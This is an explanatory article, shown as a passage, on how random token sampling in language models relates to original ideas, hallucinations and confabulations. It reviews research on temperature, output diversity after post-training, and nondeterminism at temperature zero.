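# Randomness in language model outputs as a source of new ideas and of errors

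## How chat models choose words, and what counts as a new idea or a confabulation

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the computed probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next one.

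Because of sampling, a chat model can give two different answers to the same question. Often only the wording differs, but one run may produce a sound idea that nobody has written down before, while another produces a made-up date, court case or protein function in the same confident tone. Authors use a handful of terms for these outcomes, some of them with conflicting meanings.

### From scores to a random draw

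At its last step the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The score of token i is z_i, and its probability is p_i. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula first divides every score by the temperature, T, so T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Lowering T widens the gaps between scores, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising T has the opposite effect.

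If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials of the scores at T = 1 are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5. The top token's probability is therefore 20.1/28.5, or 0.71. The same calculation gives the other entries, though some rows don't sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Temperature | Token with score 3 | Token with score 2 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
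| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Changing the temperature, T, changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The top token is about 400 times as likely as the bottom one at T = 0.5, about 20 times at T = 1, and between four and five times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and the randomness disappears. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

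Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, and flattening the distribution spreads probability across all of them. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists the probabilities for the next token in a sentence that explains a rainbow by the "refraction, reflection and dispersion of". Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4% and raises that of "moisture" from 0.05% to 2.7%. The combined probability of six leading candidates falls from 99.9% to about 54%, and the rest goes to a long tail of words that mostly make no sense there.

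Many systems therefore discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches p. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues propose, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. In each case, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then draws from those tokens.

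In the three-token example at T = 1, a top-p cut-off of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, because the first reaches only 0.71 and the second brings the total to 0.96. The third token is dropped, and the other two are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 2 the first two tokens reach only 0.88, so the third is kept as well. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 also excludes the third token at T = 1, where its threshold is 0.07, and admits it at T = 2, where the threshold is about 0.055. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of both methods, since a high temperature lifts poor candidates over the threshold along with good ones. Min-p does better on the rainbow sentence. At T = 3 it keeps only "light" (81%) and "sunlight" (19%), while top-p still admits "moisture".

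Many models let developers set temperature, top-p and top-k, and much of the research on randomness depends on that. Google and Anthropic, however, now restrict these settings or are phasing them out. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation, records that Google deprecated all three on 21 July. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave them out of their requests. For an earlier model in the family, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page gives the permitted values: temperature 1.0 or unset, top-p at least 0.99 or unset, and no top-k. These limits give developers almost no control over the randomness, but the model still chooses words by random draw. On models that still allow changes, experiments can test how the settings affect stories and factual accuracy.

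### How an early draw commits the rest of the text

Once the software has drawn a token, that token becomes part of the input for every later step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A standard chat model cannot erase what it has written, but it can add a correction. Text-diffusion models, which fill in a block of text over several passes, are an exception. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one such model changing an early answer from 9 to the correct 8 once the reasoning further down the page had formed, though in other cases the early answer became fixed.

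Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much a single token affects the rest of a model's reply. In their simplest example, a model is asked who the British head of state is. It answers Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. To look for such tokens systematically, they had GPT-3.5 write one reply, replaced each token in turn with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and let the model finish the reply 30 times from each alternative. They then tracked how the distribution of final answers changed from token to token.

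One of the test questions required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from points before token 34 most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the reply named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and nearly every continuation from there ended with her name. The next step of the reasoning placed her in a film she had not appeared in. The reply was produced by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the mistake. A similar error occurred on a physics question. The equation already written worked out to the correct value, 8.9, but the model gave the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 only 29%, so the answer came out as 9.8. Random sampling would have had a better chance of producing the correct answer here than greedy decoding did.

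How often such forks occur depends on the task. With 30 questions per task, Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt change in 43% of replies on a general-knowledge exam, in 7% of short stories with two permitted endings, and in none of the replies about coin flips. They described GPT-3.5's behaviour as chaotic, but part of that impression came from small samples. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, sampling up to 1,000 continuations per position. Most of the jitter disappeared, leaving long stretches where the distribution of answers barely changes, separated by a few points where it jumps, which suggests that most token draws affect only the phrasing.

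Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends heavily on how hard the problem is for it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts at competition mathematics by a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, cut each at ten places, and let the model continue 16 times from every cut. In the attempts it plots, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but past some point the success rate fell sharply and stayed low. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, had solved correctly, inserted a wrong step into the written reasoning, and had the model continue from there. The model followed the wrong step to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases. The figure was 3.9% on school arithmetic and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. In the remaining cases, the model either openly corrected the step or continued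 as if it were not there. An early token therefore changes the probabilities of everything after it, but on easy problems the rest of the input can outweigh it.

Factual writing shows the same dependence on earlier text. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built questions on which GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then invented a false justification for it. GPT-4 could identify 87% of its own mistakes, so most of the false justifications came from the answer it had already given rather than from missing knowledge. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared claims within long replies and found that a claim was more likely to lack support when the claim before it lacked support. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model of one family and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison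 used only replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which removes some of the effect of hard topics but probably not all of it. The title overstates the result, because the larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall and the ratio rose largely because isolated errors had become rarer.

### What happens before the draw

The model calculates a score for each possible next token. Apart from small numerical effects of the hardware, the same text produces the same scores each time, and randomness enters only when the software picks a token. The content of a reply, good or bad, must therefore come from the large calculation that produces the scores.

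A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with 3,584 activations per token at each, or about 150,000 per token in total. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer using weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Gemma-2-9B has about nine billion of them. Many weights across several layers contribute to a fact such as Lisbon being the capital of Portugal, and the same weights contribute to unrelated facts. A model can also use several routes to the same answer at once. Jia and Mu cite 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues in which a model solved a problem both by a shortcut and step by step, with the two routes meeting in the later layers. Such a shortcut would explain why a planted arithmetic error so often did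 no harm.

Developers train chat models in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. In the second stage, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and rewarding the replies they prefer. The software still draws each token using the model's scores, but post-training changes those scores. It makes an answer more likely than another question, and it can also raise the probability of abstention, a reply such as "I don't know". Developers of open models often label the post-trained version with a suffix such as "Instruct".

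Researchers have three standard tools for studying a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the reply from the activations alone. In an ablation, researchers remove or overwrite one component to see how the output changes. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the activations at a chosen layer to change the output in an intended way.

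A probe can predict a model's behaviour from its activations even when steering along the probe's direction does little to change that behaviour. Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted, well above chance, whether Gemma would follow the planted error, correct it or ignore it. When they steered along the direction the probe had found, in 11,556 generated replies, the behaviour did not flip at any layer or strength they tried. Steering with eight directions flipped about a quarter of the error-following cases at the strongest setting.

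### Hallucination, confabulation and consistent error

A hallucination is fluent content, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported. This is close to the definition in Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*. A dragon in a bedtime story is not a hallucination, because the story does not present it as fact. An abstention is not one either, though researchers often fail to make that distinction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and four said they had done so in their own work.

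*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as hallucinated claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, especially the random seed, which is the number that starts the random draw. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. The paper distinguishes confabulation from cases in which the model is wrong every time, for instance because its training text repeats a common misconception. A blog post of the same title by OATML, the research group behind the work, explains that the test is to ask again with another seed and see whether the answer changes.

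Kim and colleagues define a confabulation almost the opposite way, as an error that survives every paraphrase, instruction and decoding setting they try, without the model ever expressing doubt. If any variation produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". In their scheme, the sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion, and a popular myth that the model repeats under any phrasing would be a confabulation. The two definitions agree only when a model gives a different wrong date each time and never the right one. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the difference reflects an unsettled term rather than rival camps. The difference is substantial, since 62% of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues collected from two models under answer-only instructions were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

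Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, depart further from both. They define confabulation as an impulse towards narrative, which fills gaps in the available information with a plausible and self-consistent story, and they argue that it has value. They cite a classifier that rated hallucinated replies as more story-like than truthful ones in three collections of dialogue. But in one collection, people had written the hallucinated replies. In the collection of ChatGPT output, hallucinated replies averaged 0.655 and truthful ones 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported link between story-likeness and coherence is statistically significant but explains well under 1% of the variation. These measurements do little to establish that invention and storytelling share something, though the idea may still be right.

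Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation is the most useful for studying random draws, because it depends on what a second draw would produce. They define a confabulation as a hallucination whose content is arbitrary, so another draw would probably give a different falsehood and might occasionally give the truth. A consistent error is a false answer that the model repeats on nearly every draw.

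### Creativity and the four combinations

Under the standard definition in psychology, a creative product is both new and appropriate to its task. Depending on the task, "appropriate" can mean correct, useful or fitting. A random string of letters is new but not appropriate.

Alansari and Luqman separate creativity from hallucination partly by intention: creativity is deliberate and serves a goal, while hallucination is unintended. Intention is hard to apply to sampled text, since the same model, prompt and setting can produce both. Their other criterion, that creativity need not violate accuracy, is easier to apply because someone can check the output. Likewise, original synthesis is output that is new relative to a stated body of earlier work and passes a check of its validity or usefulness. Both the earlier work and the check need to be specified in each case, because a proof that is new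 to a user may be known to specialists, and a business plan that a reader approves may fail in the market.

Crossing new or known with valid or invalid gives four combinations.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| New | Original synthesis. A user asks for a shorter proof of a step in a draft; the model returns an argument that appears in none of the works the draft cites, and a proof checker accepts it. | Often a confabulation. A user asks what the STARD10 protein does; the model answers that it inhibits the mTOR signalling pathway, and on another draw that it regulates meiosis. STARD10 transports lipids. |
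| Known | Recall. A user asks which country has fado as its national music; the model answers Portugal. | Often a consistent error. A user asks whether the naked eye can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon; the model repeats the old myth that it can. |

The STARD10 and fado answers are real output from Llama 2, an open model that Farquhar and colleagues tested; the other two are illustrations. The right-hand column includes the word "often" because an answer can be both new and consistent. For example, a model with a systematic flaw in its reasoning can make a consistent error, producing the same falsehood on every draw, even if nobody has written that falsehood before.

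The softmax formula does not distinguish the four cells, because its only inputs are the scores and the temperature. The scores carry some information about truth because much of the training text is true, which is why "light" gets 98.3% in the sentence about the rainbow. But the wrong digit in the physics problem got 54%. The draw adds no information, and the same operation can produce an original argument or an imaginary protein function, so whatever separates the two must come from something other than the draw.

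## What changing the randomness of sampling does to stories, facts and ideas

If the random draw adds no information, making it more random should not by itself make a model more inventive. Yet people often advise users to lower the temperature for facts and raise it for stories, on the assumption that raising it trades accuracy for creativity. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring whether higher temperatures make stories more original and factual answers less reliable.

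### Temperature as the "creativity parameter"

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the claim for stories in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures, from 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, to 2.0. A top-k cut-off of 50 kept the text readable at high temperatures.

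They chose four conditions that a creative story has to meet. Novelty is how far the story differs from others, and typicality is how well it still fits the form of a story. Cohesion means that the sentences and events connect properly, and coherence means that a reader can follow the story. The reference for comparison was the story that greedy decoding produces from the same prompt. Thirty-six volunteers, most with little experience of writing or reviewing fiction, each read it and then rated five other stories, from a pool of 31, on five-point scales.

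Novelty ratings rose by 0.31 points for each unit of temperature, or about 0.6 points over the whole range. The stories also became about 0.5 points harder to follow over the range, an effect that only just reached statistical significance. Temperature had no significant effect on typicality or cohesion. The volunteers did not agree closely about what was novel. Their reliability score was 0.55, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

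Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and used software to compare them with the reference story. The software compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Stories generated at high temperatures were only slightly less similar to the reference story than those generated at low temperatures, and the ranges overlapped heavily. The researchers concluded that a high temperature makes an unusual story turn up sooner in a small sample but does not widen the range of stories the model can produce.

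Changing the temperature does not change how the model ranks the possible next tokens, so after the same text a top-k cut-off of 50 keeps the same 50 tokens at every temperature. With that cut-off, the model can write any story at 0.5 that it can write at 2.0, though it may take a very large number of attempts.

The experiment was small, with one prompt and one model that is now old. Its standard of novelty was also weak, because the volunteers compared each story with only one other story by the same model, and a story can differ from the model's most likely story and still be a cliché.

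### Stories from newer models

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used a stronger comparison. They collected 44 prompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words, from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post ideas and others write the stories. Ten models wrote two stories per prompt. A judge saw one reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference.

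D K and Hatzel's main measure is self-similarity, which is how often a judge finds a reference story more similar to a story from the same source than to one from a different source. All human writers count as one source. The judge was a program that agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time. Self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models, but 30.8% for humans, so the judge matched a human story with a model's story more often than with another person's story on the same prompt. D K and Hatzel suggest that the largest models converge on an average narrative that is fairly close to many human stories, while the human stories are far from each other.

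D K and Hatzel tested the sampling settings on three versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. The second, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and the training rewards the good ones. The researchers generated stories at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, combined with four top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0.

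Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature clearly affected only the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, whose self-similarity fell from 99.2% at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9% at 1.0. The two later versions hardly changed. Even at 1.0, the judge rarely found a story from the first version closer to a human story than to another model's.

The softmax formula offers a likely reason. If the top token's score is 1 point ahead of the next, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the top token from 2.7 times as likely as the next to about 150 times. If the lead is 10 points, the top token is 22,000 times as likely even at a temperature of 1, so the software picks it practically every time at either setting. D K and Hatzel cite earlier findings that post-training changes the probabilities in a way that makes temperature ineffective.

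This test was also limited, because it only tried temperatures up to 1.0, it only covered small models from one family, and the judge for this part was a weaker program that agreed with the human annotators 77% of the time. It still shows that adjusting the temperature within its ordinary range does little to improve the stories of a fully post-trained model of this kind.

### Facts at temperature zero and one

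The other half of the claim is that a low temperature protects accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,094 questions about roughly 400 disagreements between published sources over obscure facts. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The instructions tell the model to state every answer it recalls and to admit it if it knows none. Recall is complete if the reply contains all the documented answers and no wrong one, and failed if it contains none of them or includes a wrong one.

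For four open models, Pan and colleagues ran all the questions at temperatures of 0 and 1 and changed nothing else.

| Model | Complete recall at 0 | Complete recall at 1 | Failed recall at 0 | Failed recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

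The largest difference in complete recall was 0.46 percentage points, or five questions out of 1,094. Three of the four models failed slightly less often at temperature zero, and the fourth failed slightly more often. Failed recall includes both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the models invented more at the higher temperature, but any increase was small.

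Other factors mattered far more. Letting GPT-OSS-120B reason before answering raised its complete recall by 12.9 points. Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each answer. A one-standard-deviation increase in support for the less common answer went with a 15.1-point rise in complete recall. This correlation is plausible, though the collection only approximates each model's training data.

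Temperature probably matters so little to factual accuracy for two reasons. When a model has learned a fact well, it scores the right token far above the others, so a random draw will usually select it. When a model has not learned the fact, its most likely token is also a guess, and greedy decoding returns the same guess each time. A temperature of zero therefore makes errors repeatable, which can give users a false impression that the model is sure.

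The averages in the table can stay the same even when many answers change, because a model at a temperature of 1 may correctly answer some questions it got wrong at 0 and miss about as many that it got right. The result also doesn't extend to much higher temperatures, where improbable tokens start to spoil the text.

### Where post-training removes variety

How much variety temperature can add depends on how concentrated the model's scores already are, so the larger question is when they became so concentrated. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety across 13 published versions of Olmo 3 7B. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested opinions. Their main measure of variety is the average distance in meaning between two answers, calculated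 as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings.

The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

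The reasoning model lost nearly all its variety in the first stage of training, when it learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions, all from just two other models. The developers built the chat model by training this first-stage model further on examples from a broader range of sources. That restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, but preference optimisation then removed much of what had been restored. Karouzos and colleagues blame the narrowness of the training examples more than the training method. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the chat model started from an already narrowed model.

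The base model's outputs were 11% less varied at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0, compared with the 62% of variety lost in the first stage of training the reasoning model. Top-p also rose from 0.7 to 0.95 when the temperature was lowered. A looser cut-off normally adds variety, so temperature alone may well have a larger effect, though it would have to be much larger to match that of training. The 11% is an average, and results ranged from a gain of about 10% on one set of news summaries to a loss of about a third on one set of programming problems.

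More varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. On story prompts, a measure of variety in vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader who compares two such stories may not notice that the plots are much the same, because the sentences differ. Preventing the reasoning model from writing out its reasoning did not restore the variety, and it made many of the answers worse.

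Some of the variety that post-training removed consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If post-training had removed only mistakes, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. This was nearly true on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, where less than 10% of the loss was among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. The base model's variety included both errors and alternative good answers, and post-training cut both in proportions that depended on the task.

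Stories have no such check. The 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 clearly different ones for the base model and about 2.6 after full post-training. Yet a language model judge preferred the post-trained model's story to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Each reader therefore gets a better story, but there is less variety across readers. The version post-trained with reinforcement learning alone kept almost all of the base model's variety on stories, but its stories were judged about as good as the base model's.

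### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models mostly settle on the same favourite answers, so switching between models gives users little extra variety. They selected 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

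Raising the temperature to 2.0, with min-p sampling to remove the least likely tokens, reduced the number of near-identical pairs of answers. However, 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. The plot showed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

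Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how Jiang and colleagues interpret these results. They repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models, collecting 50 answers from each. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an embedding. In their data, it captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, and three clustering methods that used far more of the variation each found more than two groups. They then had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The figures total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

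The two-cluster description does look wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more original. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, and found the river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so one metaphor dominates and the others are rare. They also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it an unusually favourable example for showing similarity.

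Their objection to the baseline is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how different ideas were identified. The 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported is two to three times as high, so some convergence remains, though much less than the original comparison implied. In a reworded version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the unrelated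 pairs a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline", and describe the two groups only as prominent regions of the plot.

Neither paper compares the models' answers with human answers to the same requests. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

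*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on other prompts. The study took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection, each with about three answers written by volunteers, and drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open models. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between the last two figures, which differ by 0.093. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages, while in Basque people's answers were more alike.

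The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could distort the comparison. To check the larger gap, between one model's answers and different people's, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and counted shared strings of letters instead of using embeddings. The gap barely changed. They also found that the smallest models looked very diverse in some languages because they were producing incoherent strings of characters, which score well on any measure that rewards only difference.

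Together, these results make it likely that current models, at least open ones, are moderately more alike than people are. The human average of 0.657 is close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, but the comparison is rough because the prompts differ.

### Other ways to get different answers

Google and Anthropic are restricting or phasing out the temperature setting, so users of their newest models have to get variety by varying the prompt or using more than one model. People who run open models on their own machines can still set the temperature as they like.

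The simplest way to increase variety is to reword the request, and this is Schaeffer and colleagues' third disagreement with *Artificial Hivemind*. *Artificial Hivemind* originally concluded that the remedy must come from training, because min-p sampling had failed to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about prompts, and an earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors had found no gain in diversity from min-p. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on 12 topics. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and it more than tripled one measure of how many independent directions the embeddings spread across, from 13.8 to 44.8.

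It is less clear whether the models had more ideas. When a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But under the strongest wordings, the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers could be original or muddled, and nobody checked their quality. The results show that prompt wording can change the measurements without retraining, but they fall well short of showing that a better prompt solves the problem.

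Asking models directly for something different has also had limited success. In another experiment, D K and Hatzel had models write stories in turn, giving each one all the earlier model-written stories for the prompt and an instruction to write something as different from them as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones.

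In verbalized sampling, a user asks a model for several answers at once with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and an estimate of how likely each one is. Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues introduced the method in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). They trace the loss of variety partly to post-training, because the people who rate replies tend to prefer familiar text. As a result, a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a set with probabilities produces something closer to the range of jokes the model learned as a base model. In their creative writing tests, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. The model generates the probabilities in its reply as ordinary text, so they are not measurements of the probabilities the software uses to draw tokens.

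In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) changed the language of the draft that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. They started the draft with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 14 other languages, and started the answer with a phrase in English. The model therefore reasoned in a language such as Italian or Hebrew and replied in English.

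Researchers drew 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and counted how many differed in substance. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 4.3 when the model reasoned in English to 5.4 when it reasoned in other languages. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it rose from 5.7 to 6.9. Languages whose activations were further from those for English tended to give more variety. With Qwen3-8B, Chinese added almost nothing, while Hebrew raised the average to 6.2. Mixing several languages across the 15 draws increased variety further.

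An automatic quality score fell by about one to two points out of 100 on average, which Xu and Zhang regard as negligible. But the DeepSeek model's score fell from 95.8 to 89.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew, one of the languages in which its answers varied most. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from weaker reasoning in languages the model knows less well.

Another approach moves the randomness from the output to the input. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Chen Henry Wu and colleagues trained models on small artificial puzzles, such as finding two points in a hidden network that share a parent. A program could check whether each output was valid and whether it was in the training data, so the puzzles tested original synthesis on a small scale. The researchers placed a meaningless random string before every training example and supplied new strings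 at test time. Different strings led to different valid solutions even with greedy decoding, and the method worked about as well as temperature sampling, sometimes better.

Their explanation is that a random string at the start lets the model plan around a single solution before it writes anything, whereas ordinary sampling requires it to keep many possible solutions open until a token is drawn that settles on one. But the models had learned to use the strings, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that typing random characters into a commercial chatbot would have the same effect.

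A user can also ask a different model. Davey and colleagues found that two models' answers to a prompt differed more than two answers from one model did. Asking other models can also help with factual questions. The best single model that Pan and colleagues tested gave complete answers to 52.4% of their questions. Picking the best answer from all 32 models would have raised that to 81.2%, but someone would have to know which answer was best.

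### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so at a temperature of zero the same prompt should always give the same reply, but commercial services often return different replies. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

The cause begins with rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision and the order in which they add numbers can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token.

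Rounding causes variation only when the order of the additions changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. For efficiency, the software divides the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The scores for one user's prompt can thus depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. Once a different token is chosen, the rest of the reply can diverge.

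He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the software ran more slowly.

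Both versions of the birthplace are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Every reply had the right birthday. Feynman is famous, and his birth date appears in many texts.

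## Invented birthdays: the statistics of guessing at rare facts

The birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is much harder to find in print than Richard Feynman's. In May 2025, Kalai and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The answers were confabulations because the model gave a different false date each time.

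Kalai, Nachum and colleagues open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) with this example. They prove that a model trained only to predict text should invent facts of this kind even if its training text contains no mistakes. The argument covers base models first, then the post-training that ought to remove the errors but often doesn't. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

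### Generating and checking

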